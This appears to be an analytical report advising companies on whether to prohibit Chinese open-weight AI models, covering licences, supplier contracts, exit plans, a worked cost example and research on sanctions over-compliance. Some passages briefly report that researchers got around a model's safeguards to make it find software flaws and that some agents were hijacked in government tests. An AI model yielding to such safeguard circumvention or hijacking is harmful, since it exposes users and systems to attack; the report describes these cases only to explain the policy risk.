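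Lawyers at these companies may have set conditions on the use of Chinese models that the founders and engineers who commented publicly didn't mention. DoorDash told House investigators that its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers and that it had approved and deployed some of them, according to IANS. The word "approved" suggests that someone reviewed those models first, so DoorDash may belong in the second group or somewhere between the two.

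A company can also set different policies for different uses. Atalan expects businesses to use an open model for one task and Claude for another. A software company could ban Chinese models from its government work, allow an American-hosted Qwen to handle customer messages, and let engineers try any model on invented data. Its lawyers would have more to supervise, but the rules would fit the risks better than a single policy would.

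### The legal exposures

Lawyers have a long list of concerns about Chinese open-weight models, but many of these concerns also apply to American ones. A company that replaces Qwen with an American open-weight model will therefore still have some of the same legal problems.

| Exposure | What could go wrong | Would an American open-weight model avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Licence terms | The company's use breaks a condition it overlooked | Not necessarily |
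| Missing indemnity | Someone sues over an output and no supplier shares the cost | Usually not |
| Disputed training data | A rights holder objects to how the developer built the model | Only partly |
| Privacy | Personal data leaks or reaches the wrong company | Not if both models run on the same servers |
| Customer contracts | The company has promised not to use Chinese models | Yes, unless it derives from a Chinese model |
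| Investment or sale | An investor or buyer objects to the model | Mostly |

**Licences.** Cooley calls the licence the threshold issue. Open-weight developers increasingly write their own terms, which can limit commercial use, require credit to the developer, or force a company to publish any modified version. A company might be free to use a model internally but need permission to put it in a product. Lawyers therefore have to approve a specific version for a specific use, rather than all of Qwen, for example, because Alibaba has released versions of it under different licences.

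Lawyers need to read model licences closely. The Kimi K3 licence, for example, requires a separate agreement with Moonshot if a company runs a "model-as-a-service" business, meaning one that sells access to a model, and its total revenue exceeds $20 million. An airline above that threshold probably wouldn't need an agreement to sort its own emails with K3, but it probably would if it sold other companies access to K3, even if those sales earned very little.

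Software companies are in a less certain position. A company whose coding tool lets customers type prompts into K3 is selling more than access to the model, but a lawyer at Moonshot might argue that it is still a model-as-a-service business. The safest course is to ask Moonshot for a written answer before launch. A company that rents K3 from a host should ask whether the host has signed its own agreement, because it could lose the service if the host had no right to provide it. Just Security warns that customers might never see the terms of such an agreement.

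Seth Hays of the Center for European Policy Analysis objects that DeepSeek V3's licence left out the usual restriction on using a model in policing, courts or immigration decisions. He writes that open-model licences often include about 13 rules against harmful uses (CEPA). The omission is more an ethical concern than a legal risk for users, because it gives them more freedom. Tencent's vague clause about other countries' morals is a greater risk to a company.

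Lambert thought in 2025 that the licences for two American models, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, were much more restrictive than those for the leading Chinese models, and just as likely to stop an IT department from approving a model.

**Indemnities.** Large AI companies often promise to defend business customers if someone claims that a model's output infringes a copyright. A company that downloads free weights usually gets no such promise. Cooley warns that it may also lack protection against claims over harmful, inaccurate or discriminatory outputs. If a self-hosted model rejected job applicants because of their age, the employer would probably have to defend itself alone. A managed host may offer some protection, which gives lawyers a reason to prefer one even when the company has its own servers.

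**Training data.** Cooley notes that copyright owners have mostly sued the companies that build models, not the businesses that use them, but the law is unsettled. Distillation could also lead to trade-secret claims, because American law can reach someone who uses a secret while having reason to know that another company obtained it improperly. The federal agencies' September advisory could make it harder for an American user to claim it had no reason to know. But labs would struggle to show that answers they had sold were secret, and none is publicly known to have brought such a case against a user. This risk looks small, but a company with no indemnity would bear all of it.

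Employees who use a Chinese developer's app could break privacy laws or their company's promises to customers about where data will go. A company that hosts the model itself avoids that problem, but it takes on legal duties, such as reporting any breach, without the help that a contract with a hosting provider might offer.

**Customer contracts.** A company's customers may not allow Chinese models. A bank that buys case-management software, for example, could require its supplier to use only American models or to get permission before changing models. The supplier would then be in breach if an engineer switched to Kimi to save money, even though the switch was legal. Business contracts are usually confidential, so little public evidence shows how common these terms are. Cooley tells companies to consider their "customer commitments" when they decide how to host a model.

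**Investors and buyers.** Hays urges venture capital firms to make their start-ups check model licences and choose those with less commercial and political risk. A company buying a start-up has even more reason to check. SpaceX, which has large Pentagon contracts, has bought Anysphere, the maker of the Kimi-based Composer 2. Reuters' account doesn't give the terms of the deal, but a buyer with defense contracts would want to know whether it could use the product in that work and how long it would take to replace the base model. If the answers were unsatisfactory, it could ask for a lower price or insist that the model be replaced before the sale.

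### Cautious and permissive legal advice

Published law-firm advice seems divided. Rumberger Kirk's *What DeepSeek Can Teach Legal Teams About Creating Stronger GenAI Policies* (April 2025) advised companies to "limit or prohibit" employees' use of foreign-owned AI tools like DeepSeek until they could fully assess the tools' security and compliance. Cooley's guidance of August 12, 2026 is more permissive, advising companies to review a foreign model's origin, data practices and security as part of standard diligence "rather than as a bar to adoption".

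The two firms disagree less than these quotations suggest. Rumberger Kirk was mainly writing about employees who type confidential information into a service that stores it in China. It cited DeepSeek's privacy policy, the reach of Chinese surveillance and an expert view that the service didn't comply with European privacy law. Cooley was writing about model weights that a company runs itself or uses through a host. A company could follow both firms' advice by blocking DeepSeek's app and reviewing its weights.

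Rumberger Kirk and Cooley differ on what to do when the facts are incomplete. Rumberger Kirk would keep a tool restricted until the company can "fully assess" it, which could amount to a permanent ban if the developer never provides enough information. Cooley accepts that some facts will remain unknown and asks companies to trace a model's history "to the extent possible". Its approach is more practical for open-weight models, because few developers of any nationality disclose everything about their training data. But it relies on the company to recognize when the missing information is too important to ignore.

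The timing also helps explain the difference. Rumberger Kirk was advising lawyers a few months after a new chatbot took many people by surprise. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) reported that by the summer of 2026, businesses were weighing the models' lower costs against security and governance concerns. Many had already adopted them.

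### Finding out which models a company uses

All three policies depend on an inventory of the company's AI models. Baker McKenzie's *A shifting AI policy landscape* suggests recording each model, its vendor, where it runs, which country's laws apply, what data passes through it and which business functions need it. The law firm suggests testing the list by asking which business processes would fail if a particular model became unavailable.

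A company will find some of the AI models it uses in its cloud bills and purchasing records. It will miss others unless it also searches its servers and laptops for downloaded weights, checks which AI services its software calls, and asks engineers what they are testing. Free models are especially easy to miss because nobody has to approve a payment.

The next job is to trace each model back to its base. Engineers can start with the documentation and licence file that came with the weights, but these may be incomplete. Tom's Hardware notes that companies routinely retrain, compress or distill models, which obscures their origin. A derivative often keeps its base model's tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, so engineers can identify its model family from an unusual vocabulary. Distillation is harder to detect because the new model need not contain any of the original's weights or components.

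The lawyers also have to decide which models count as Chinese, as Congress would if it wrote a ban. A company worried mainly about hidden flaws would need to cover every model derived from Chinese weights, while one worried about the developer's influence might accept a version that an American company maintains. Employees could apply the policy differently unless it gives examples.

### Questions and promises from suppliers

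A company has to depend on its suppliers for information about the AI models in the products it buys. Many suppliers will answer a loosely worded question truthfully without revealing what the company wants to know.

| Loose question | How a supplier could answer truthfully | Better question |
|---|---|---|
| Do you use Chinese AI? | "No," because an American company made the finished model | What is the base model of every AI feature, including features you or others have retrained? |
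| Does any data go to China? | "No," because an American host runs the model | Who hosts each model, in which country, and which companies can see our data? |
| Do you use DeepSeek? | "No," because it uses Kimi | Which developers released the models behind this product? |
| Is the model approved? | "Yes," by the supplier's own engineers | Who tested this version, for what risks, and may we see the results? |
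| Which model do you use now? | A correct answer that changes next month | Will you tell us before you replace or add a model? |

The company can then turn the answers into contract terms. A strict term might bar the supplier from providing the service with any model released by a Chinese company, or any model descended from one, unless the customer agrees in writing. This would cover Composer 2. It probably wouldn't cover an American model trained on DeepSeek's answers, or a Chinese coding assistant that the supplier's engineers used to write the software. A customer that wants to restrict those uses as well would have to name them in the contract.

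Suppliers will often resist such a broad promise because they depend on their own suppliers. They may offer only a promise that they don't know of any Chinese model in the product. That is easier to give honestly but much less useful, since a supplier that never looked could give it too. A fair compromise is to require the supplier to search reasonably, give prompt notice if it later finds a Chinese model, and replace that model within a fixed period.

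The contract also needs to specify what happens if the promise is false. It might let the customer cancel, get a refund or make the supplier pay for the replacement. But a small start-up may not have the money to pay, so a bank that buys an important system from one may care more about how quickly it could switch to another product.

Suppliers in the middle of the chain should check that their promises to customers match the promises they get from their own vendors. If a company guarantees customers that it uses no Chinese models, but its vendors agree only to notify it when they use one, it can't control whether it keeps that guarantee. Federal contractors also have to meet separate government requirements.

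### Exceptions and exit plans

A ban without exceptions will eventually prevent someone from doing useful work. A security team might want to examine attack logs with GLM, as Hugging Face did when American models blocked its requests. A research team might need to test Kimi against a competitor. The company might buy a business that already depends on Qwen.

Each exception should name the exact version of the model, the task, the data it may process, where it will run, the person responsible and an end date. Without an end date, a three-month experiment can become part of an important product because nobody remembers it was meant to be temporary. Lawyers can set lighter terms for a test on invented data than for a tool that reads customer records. They can also require engineers to scan and review any code the model writes.

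Cooley advises companies to plan for changes in a model's licence, availability or legal status. Baker McKenzie suggests ranking these changes by how likely and how damaging they are, and preparing to use more than one model. It also recommends a tabletop exercise, in which managers talk through an imagined crisis and find out who would have to do what.

For a company that rents Kimi K3, the exercise could begin with notice from its host that the service will end in 30 days. Engineers would have to identify every product that uses K3 and estimate how long each would take to move. If the model is as deeply embedded as in DoorDash's hardest case, moving could take far longer than 30 days. The lawyers would check whether the company had promised its customers uninterrupted service, and whether it could legally run its own copy. Someone would then test a replacement on real examples of past work,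 because a model with similar benchmark scores can still mishandle the company's prompts.

The same exercise can cover American models, since customers can lose access to those too, as Anthropic's customers did in June 2026. Baker McKenzie includes an open-weight model among the backups companies might prepare in case they lose access to a service. A company that prohibits Chinese weights can keep an American open-weight model as a backup, but it should test the model before needing it.

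## Whether prohibiting the models early is a sound choice

A company that prohibits Chinese models before any law requires it gives up savings now to avoid a loss that may never happen. That is probably not worth it for most companies that run the models on American servers and sell nothing to the government, as long as they have worked out how to replace them. Prohibiting the models early makes more sense for federal contractors and for companies that would save very little by using them.

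Blocking the developers' own apps is a much easier decision than prohibiting weights that a company runs itself or rents from an American host, because the Justice Department's data rule already makes some uses of the apps illegal. When the rule was new, the law firm Alston & Bird warned that it could have a "ban"-like effect on American companies' use of DeepSeek.

### What "future liability" could mean

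The government is unlikely to punish a company later for using Kimi today, although the phrase "future liability" suggests that it could. The Constitution bars Congress from retroactively criminalizing conduct that was legal at the time, and courts assume that a civil law applies only to the future unless Congress clearly says otherwise.

The earlier technology bans fit this pattern. Most gave companies notice, and none penalized a customer for using the product before the rule took effect.

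The notice period has exceptions. Sanctions can take effect the day the Treasury announces them. The Treasury often issues a temporary licence for winding down existing business, but it doesn't have to. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models also took effect immediately. But neither sanctions nor an order of that kind penalises earlier lawful use.

Congress can also make companies pay for past conduct if it says so clearly. The Superfund law of 1980 made businesses pay to clean up waste they had dumped legally years before. No prominent proposal on Chinese AI would do anything similar to users. The closest was the hosting order that the White House considered in 2025, as Axios reported, but never issued. It could have made hosts pay for flaws in models they had installed before the order existed, but most companies aren't hosts.

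A company is more likely to get into legal trouble by overlooking a copy of a model. If Congress banned private use, an engineer's forgotten Qwen server would put the company in violation as soon as the ban took effect. Not knowing about the server might be no defense. A federal appeals court let the Commerce Department hold FedEx strictly liable for carrying packages that broke export rules, although FedEx said it didn't know what was in them. An inventory of models protects against this risk, and a company needs one whether or not it prohibits the models.

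The more likely losses are commercial. A company might have to replace a model quickly, or lose a customer that no longer accepts it. It might also have told customers that its products contained no Chinese models, or that their service would not be interrupted, and then find that this was untrue. These losses can be large, but a company can estimate and prepare for them.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a company is deciding whether to build a product on a Chinese model that would save it $200,000 a year compared with an American one. If the government banned the model, replacing it in a rush would cost $1 million.

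The company should expect to gain from using the model if the yearly saving is greater than the yearly chance of a ban multiplied by the cost of replacing the model. With a yearly saving of $200,000 and a replacement cost of $1 million, that is true as long as the company thinks the chance of a ban in the coming year is below 20%.

The company could also spend $50,000 a year on an exit plan. Engineers would keep a second model ready, test it regularly and write the software so they could switch models. The plan reduces the yearly saving to $150,000 but cuts the cost of replacement to $300,000.

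| Situation | Yearly saving | Loss if a ban comes | Use pays if the yearly chance of a ban is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exit plan | $200,000 | $1 million | 20% |
| Exit plan | $150,000 | $300,000 | 50% |
| $5 million federal contract at risk, no exit plan | $200,000 | $6 million | About 3% |
| Same contract, with a plan that doesn't save it | $150,000 | $5.3 million | About 3% |
| Same contract, with a plan that does save it | $150,000 | $300,000 | 50% |

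The exit plan costs $50,000 and would save $700,000 in a ban, so it is worth paying for if the yearly chance of a ban is above about 7%. Below that, the company would do better on average to use the model without a plan.

The federal contract matters far more than the model's price. An exit plan helps a contractor only if it works fast enough to keep the contract. The contractor also has to consider the probability of a purchasing rule, since it could lose the contract under one without any general ban, and such rules are much more common than general bans. The 3% figure assumes a loss of the full $5 million. If that were the contract's revenue and only $500,000 of it were profit, the threshold would be about 13%.

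The timing of a ban can matter as much as its likelihood. The company breaks even if it gets five years of savings before a ban, or two years if it has an exit plan. Kaspersky's general ban came six years and nine months after the first federal purchasing ban. If the gap were that long again, a company without an exit plan would save $1.35 million before paying the $1 million. It would lose more than $700,000 if the gap were 16 months, as it was for TikTok. So a lawyer who is sure that a ban will come eventually could still be wrong to prohibit the model now.

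These calculations ignore security problems, differences in quality and the cost of answering a letter from Congress. They also treat a small chance of a ruinous loss as equivalent to a certain small expense, although a start-up might not survive a $1 million bill. If a ban hit everyone at once, engineers would be harder to hire and American developers might raise their prices. Nobody knows the yearly chance of a ban well enough to distinguish 15% from 25%. The exit plan is valuable partly because it makes that guess less important.

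The example also assumes that the company hasn't started using the model. A company that already depends on it would certainly have to pay for a replacement now if it prohibited the model. It could instead prohibit new uses and keep the existing ones until it was due to rebuild them anyway.

### Why lawyers may prohibit anyway

A lawyer's incentives differ from the company's. If a Qwen-based assistant leaks customer records, or a House chairman writes to the chief executive about the model, people will ask who approved it. If a lawyer's refusal costs the company $200,000 a year, nobody is likely to ask who made that decision, because the accounts don't show savings the company missed.

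A flat rule also avoids the cost of having lawyers review each model. If a model would save $20,000 a year, a week of an outside lawyer's time could cost more than that. Lawyers also watch what their peers do, so a bank's lawyer who allows the models when every other bank prohibits them may look reckless and will have to explain the decision.

Legal scholars call this kind of caution over-compliance. *Sanctions Overcompliance* (Verdier, 2023) defines it as giving up a desirable, legal transaction because of some connection to a sanctioned country or person. Several of the causes it identifies also apply to Chinese AI. Companies can't tell exactly what a rule covers or how officials will enforce it. Checking each transaction is expensive, and companies don't want the public to associate them with the target. They also expect the rules to expand. For example, a bank may stop dealing with an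 unsanctioned Russian bank because that bank might be sanctioned soon. A lawyer who prohibits Kimi after the order on DeepSeek reasons in much the same way.

When companies can't estimate the risk of each transaction, they use rough proxies such as nationality. A rule against "Chinese AI" also relies on nationality, so it treats GLM-5.2, which no public attack hijacked in CAISI's tests, like the DeepSeek agents that did much worse.

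Verdier considers prohibiting the models early a rational response to uncertainty and points out that companies can get into trouble even when they try to stay barely within the law. Some foreign banks removed identifying details from payment messages so that American banks wouldn't delay the payments. The foreign banks said they had already checked that the payments were legal, but many paid large fines. A software company that renamed a retrained Qwen model without telling customers its origin would invite similar suspicion.

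### What research on sanctions and banks adds

The best evidence that companies react to threatened rules comes from trade with Russia. *Threat of Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) combines Russian customs records with a list of the products that nine governments sanctioned and when. It compares goods that a government was about to sanction with other goods, before and after each new round of sanctions. It controls for changes that affected all of a country's exports to Russia, such as consumer boycotts, and for changes that affected a product wherever it came from.

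Trade in the targeted goods fell many months before the sanctions took effect. Trade also fell in goods that seemed likely to be sanctioned next, even when no sanctions came. If Japan had sanctioned a machine part, for example, an exporter in Switzerland might expect its own government to follow. Russia lost almost $36 billion of imports in 2022 and 2023 because governments escalated their sanctions after April 2022, and two-thirds of that loss was in goods that the exporting country never sanctioned during the period. The expectation of sanctions reduced trade in each product less than actual sanctions did, but it affected far more products.

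This supports the idea that a rule against one Chinese developer can reduce the use of others, but we can't infer the size of the reduction because the two situations differ. Western governments had publicly promised to escalate if the war continued, while the White House has dismissed reports of a ban on Chinese models as speculation. A start-up may also have built its product on Kimi, whereas an exporter that left Russia gave up one of many markets. Encouragingly for businesses, the study found that the effect on goods that were never sanctioned weakened in later rounds, perhaps because exporters had become better at predicting what governments would do. Clearer signals from Washington might similarly lead companies to impose fewer unnecessary bans on Chinese models.

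An earlier study of the sanctions on Russia that began in 2014 is less useful because its estimate doesn't isolate over-compliance. Crozet and Hinz (2020), in *Friendly fire*, estimated that Western countries lost $42 billion in exports, mostly in products that Russia's retaliation didn't target. They attribute the drop mainly to the increased risk of doing business with Russia, which includes ordinary commercial dangers as well as fear of the law.

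Research on banks shows how a large company's caution can hurt smaller ones that depend on it. Small banks often rely on a large international bank, called a correspondent bank, to send payments abroad. In June 2014 the United States fined BNP Paribas $8.9 billion for violating sanctions, far more than the $1.1 billion the bank had set aside. Many correspondent banks then dropped whole groups of small foreign banks, a practice known as de-risking. In a survey of 91 of these smaller banks, 37% said a main reason was that the business was too small to justify the cost of extra checks, and 32% cited stricter enforcement. Only 3% mentioned weaker demand from customers.

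*Broken Relationships* (Borchert, De Haas and colleagues, 2023) measured how local banks' loss of correspondent banks affected 23,751 exporting firms in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey. It matched firms in towns where a local bank had lost one with similar firms in towns where none had. The affected firms were immediately 3.8 percentage points less likely to export, and 35.2 points less likely after four years. By then they also employed 11.8% fewer people. A newer version of the paper (Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues) adds that some other firms closed.

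If Amazon or Microsoft stopped hosting Chinese models to avoid trouble, start-ups could be harmed, like those exporters, by a decision they had no part in. But a start-up can move to another host or to an American open model more easily than a small Croatian manufacturer can replace its bank's international connections. The banks also had more to fear than a company that uses Qwen does today, because they had seen a competitor pay billions for breaking an existing law. No American company is publicly known to have paid a fine for running Chinese weights.

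How much a company loses by being cautious also depends on its circumstances. According to a study of German banks' worldwide lending, described in The Conversation, the banks' reactions to sanctions depended on where they operated, because the costs of checking customers and the risk of litigation differ between countries. A bank and a game studio in the same American city could need equally different policies on Kimi.

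### American models can be cut off too

Opponents of early prohibition can reply that companies could lose access to American models too. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and had to turn it off three days later, when it received the government's order on foreign users. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

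The order began with a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software flaws. It kept American companies from using Fable 5 for nearly three weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes tests in which several weaker models found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that anyone could still download.

The government lifted the order on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company had promised to look for weaknesses itself, tell officials about malicious use and contribute to standards for later models. Anthropic had also added a filter that blocked harmless coding requests more often than before and passed them to an older model. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced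 AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first.

A company that switches from Kimi to Fable therefore exchanges one political risk for another. Fable's customers lost access for 19 days and could use Anthropic's other models in the meantime, including Opus 4.8. Anthropic could also negotiate with the government and train a new filter to satisfy it. A ban on Kimi would probably last much longer, because Moonshot can't change the fact that it is in Beijing. However, nobody outside the company can turn off a copy of Kimi in its own data center the way Anthropic could turn off Fable in an evening.

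The episode supports having exit plans more than it supports using Chinese models. Greenberg Traurig advised customers to find every tool that could call the suspended models, including tools that automatically adopt the newest version, and to record when they stopped using the models and what they used instead. A company using a Chinese model needs to do nearly all of this too. If the company in the example already had such a plan for its American models, and could cover the Chinese one at no extra cost, it would keep the full $200,000 saving and face a $300,000 replacement cost if the model were banned. Using the Chinese model would then save money on average unless the yearly chance of a ban was above about 67%.

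### Whether early withdrawal makes a ban more likely

If many companies voluntarily stop using Chinese models, a ban becomes easier to impose because fewer people would object. The start-ups that resisted restrictions in July would have had fewer allies if DoorDash and Coinbase had already switched. American open models would also gain customers and could improve faster, which would weaken the argument that companies have no alternative.

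Early withdrawal could also make officials think a ban is unnecessary. Verdier suggests that policymakers may tolerate vague rules because they are satisfied with the result. Precise rules take work to write, and they can show evaders where the limits are.

Whether officials should welcome over-compliance depends on their goal. Verdier contrasts sanctions, which are meant to cause economic harm, with rules against money laundering, where blocking an innocent payment achieves nothing. Every company that drops Chinese models furthers the goal of reducing American dependence on Chinese developers. But if the goal is to keep insecure models away from sensitive systems, a retailer achieves nothing when it stops using Qwen to sort product reviews.

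The precedents give some support to the idea that early withdrawals by companies help bring about a ban, and little to the idea that they make one unnecessary. Large companies dropped Huawei and Kaspersky years before the wider bans, and the bans still came. These cases can't show whether the withdrawals helped cause the bans.

Company policies on Chinese models may have little effect on whether the government bans them, because companies seldom announce these policies. Officials can't conclude that companies are addressing the problem without a ban if they don't know who has stopped using the models. One company's choice is also too small to change government policy. A general counsel can reasonably ignore the effect on a ban, but a trade association that advises hundreds of members has to consider it.

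### Which companies should prohibit

The case for prohibition is strongest for companies that sell the same product to federal agencies and private customers. They already have contract duties concerning DeepSeek, and the next purchasing rule could cover Qwen or Kimi. Exporters faced a similar choice after Russia invaded Ukraine. In *To Comply or Not to Comply*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) used shipping records from neutral countries and found that firms exporting more to the sanctioning countries complied more with the sanctions. A contractor that depends on the federal government for much of its revenue has the same reason to be careful. If it can keep its government and commercial products separate, it may need to prohibit Chinese models only in the government products.

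Prohibition also makes sense for an electric utility's control systems, where the House committees want restrictions and a hijacked agent could do serious damage. It is reasonable for a start-up that hopes to sell itself to a defense contractor within a few years, since the buyer may demand that the model be replaced. A company that would save only a few thousand dollars by using the models has little reason to pay for the reviews, records and exit plan that careful use requires.

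A company that doesn't know what its engineers have downloaded can't enforce a ban, so being unable to keep track of the models is a weaker reason to prohibit them than it seems.

The case for prohibiting the models early is weak for a start-up that saves a large part of its budget by using them, has no government customers and has tested a replacement. It is even weaker for a simple task, such as summarizing support calls, that another model could take over in a week. Prohibiting the models now would be expensive for these companies, and they could handle a government ban if one came.

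Many companies fall in between, and they don't have to decide permanently. Rumberger Kirk advised restricting foreign-owned tools until a company could assess them, so a lawyer who prohibits Chinese weights on that basis should set a date to review the decision. One who allows them should decide in advance what would change the policy, such as a Commerce Department review of Moonshot, a proposed rule on hosting, or a large customer's new contract terms. A rule against a whole category of models would probably go through public comment first, as the car rule did, so a company with an exit plan could wait for the proposal and still have months to act. Sanctions might come with no warning, so a company that rents Kimi K3 from a host that depends on an agreement with Moonshot should already have a replacement ready.
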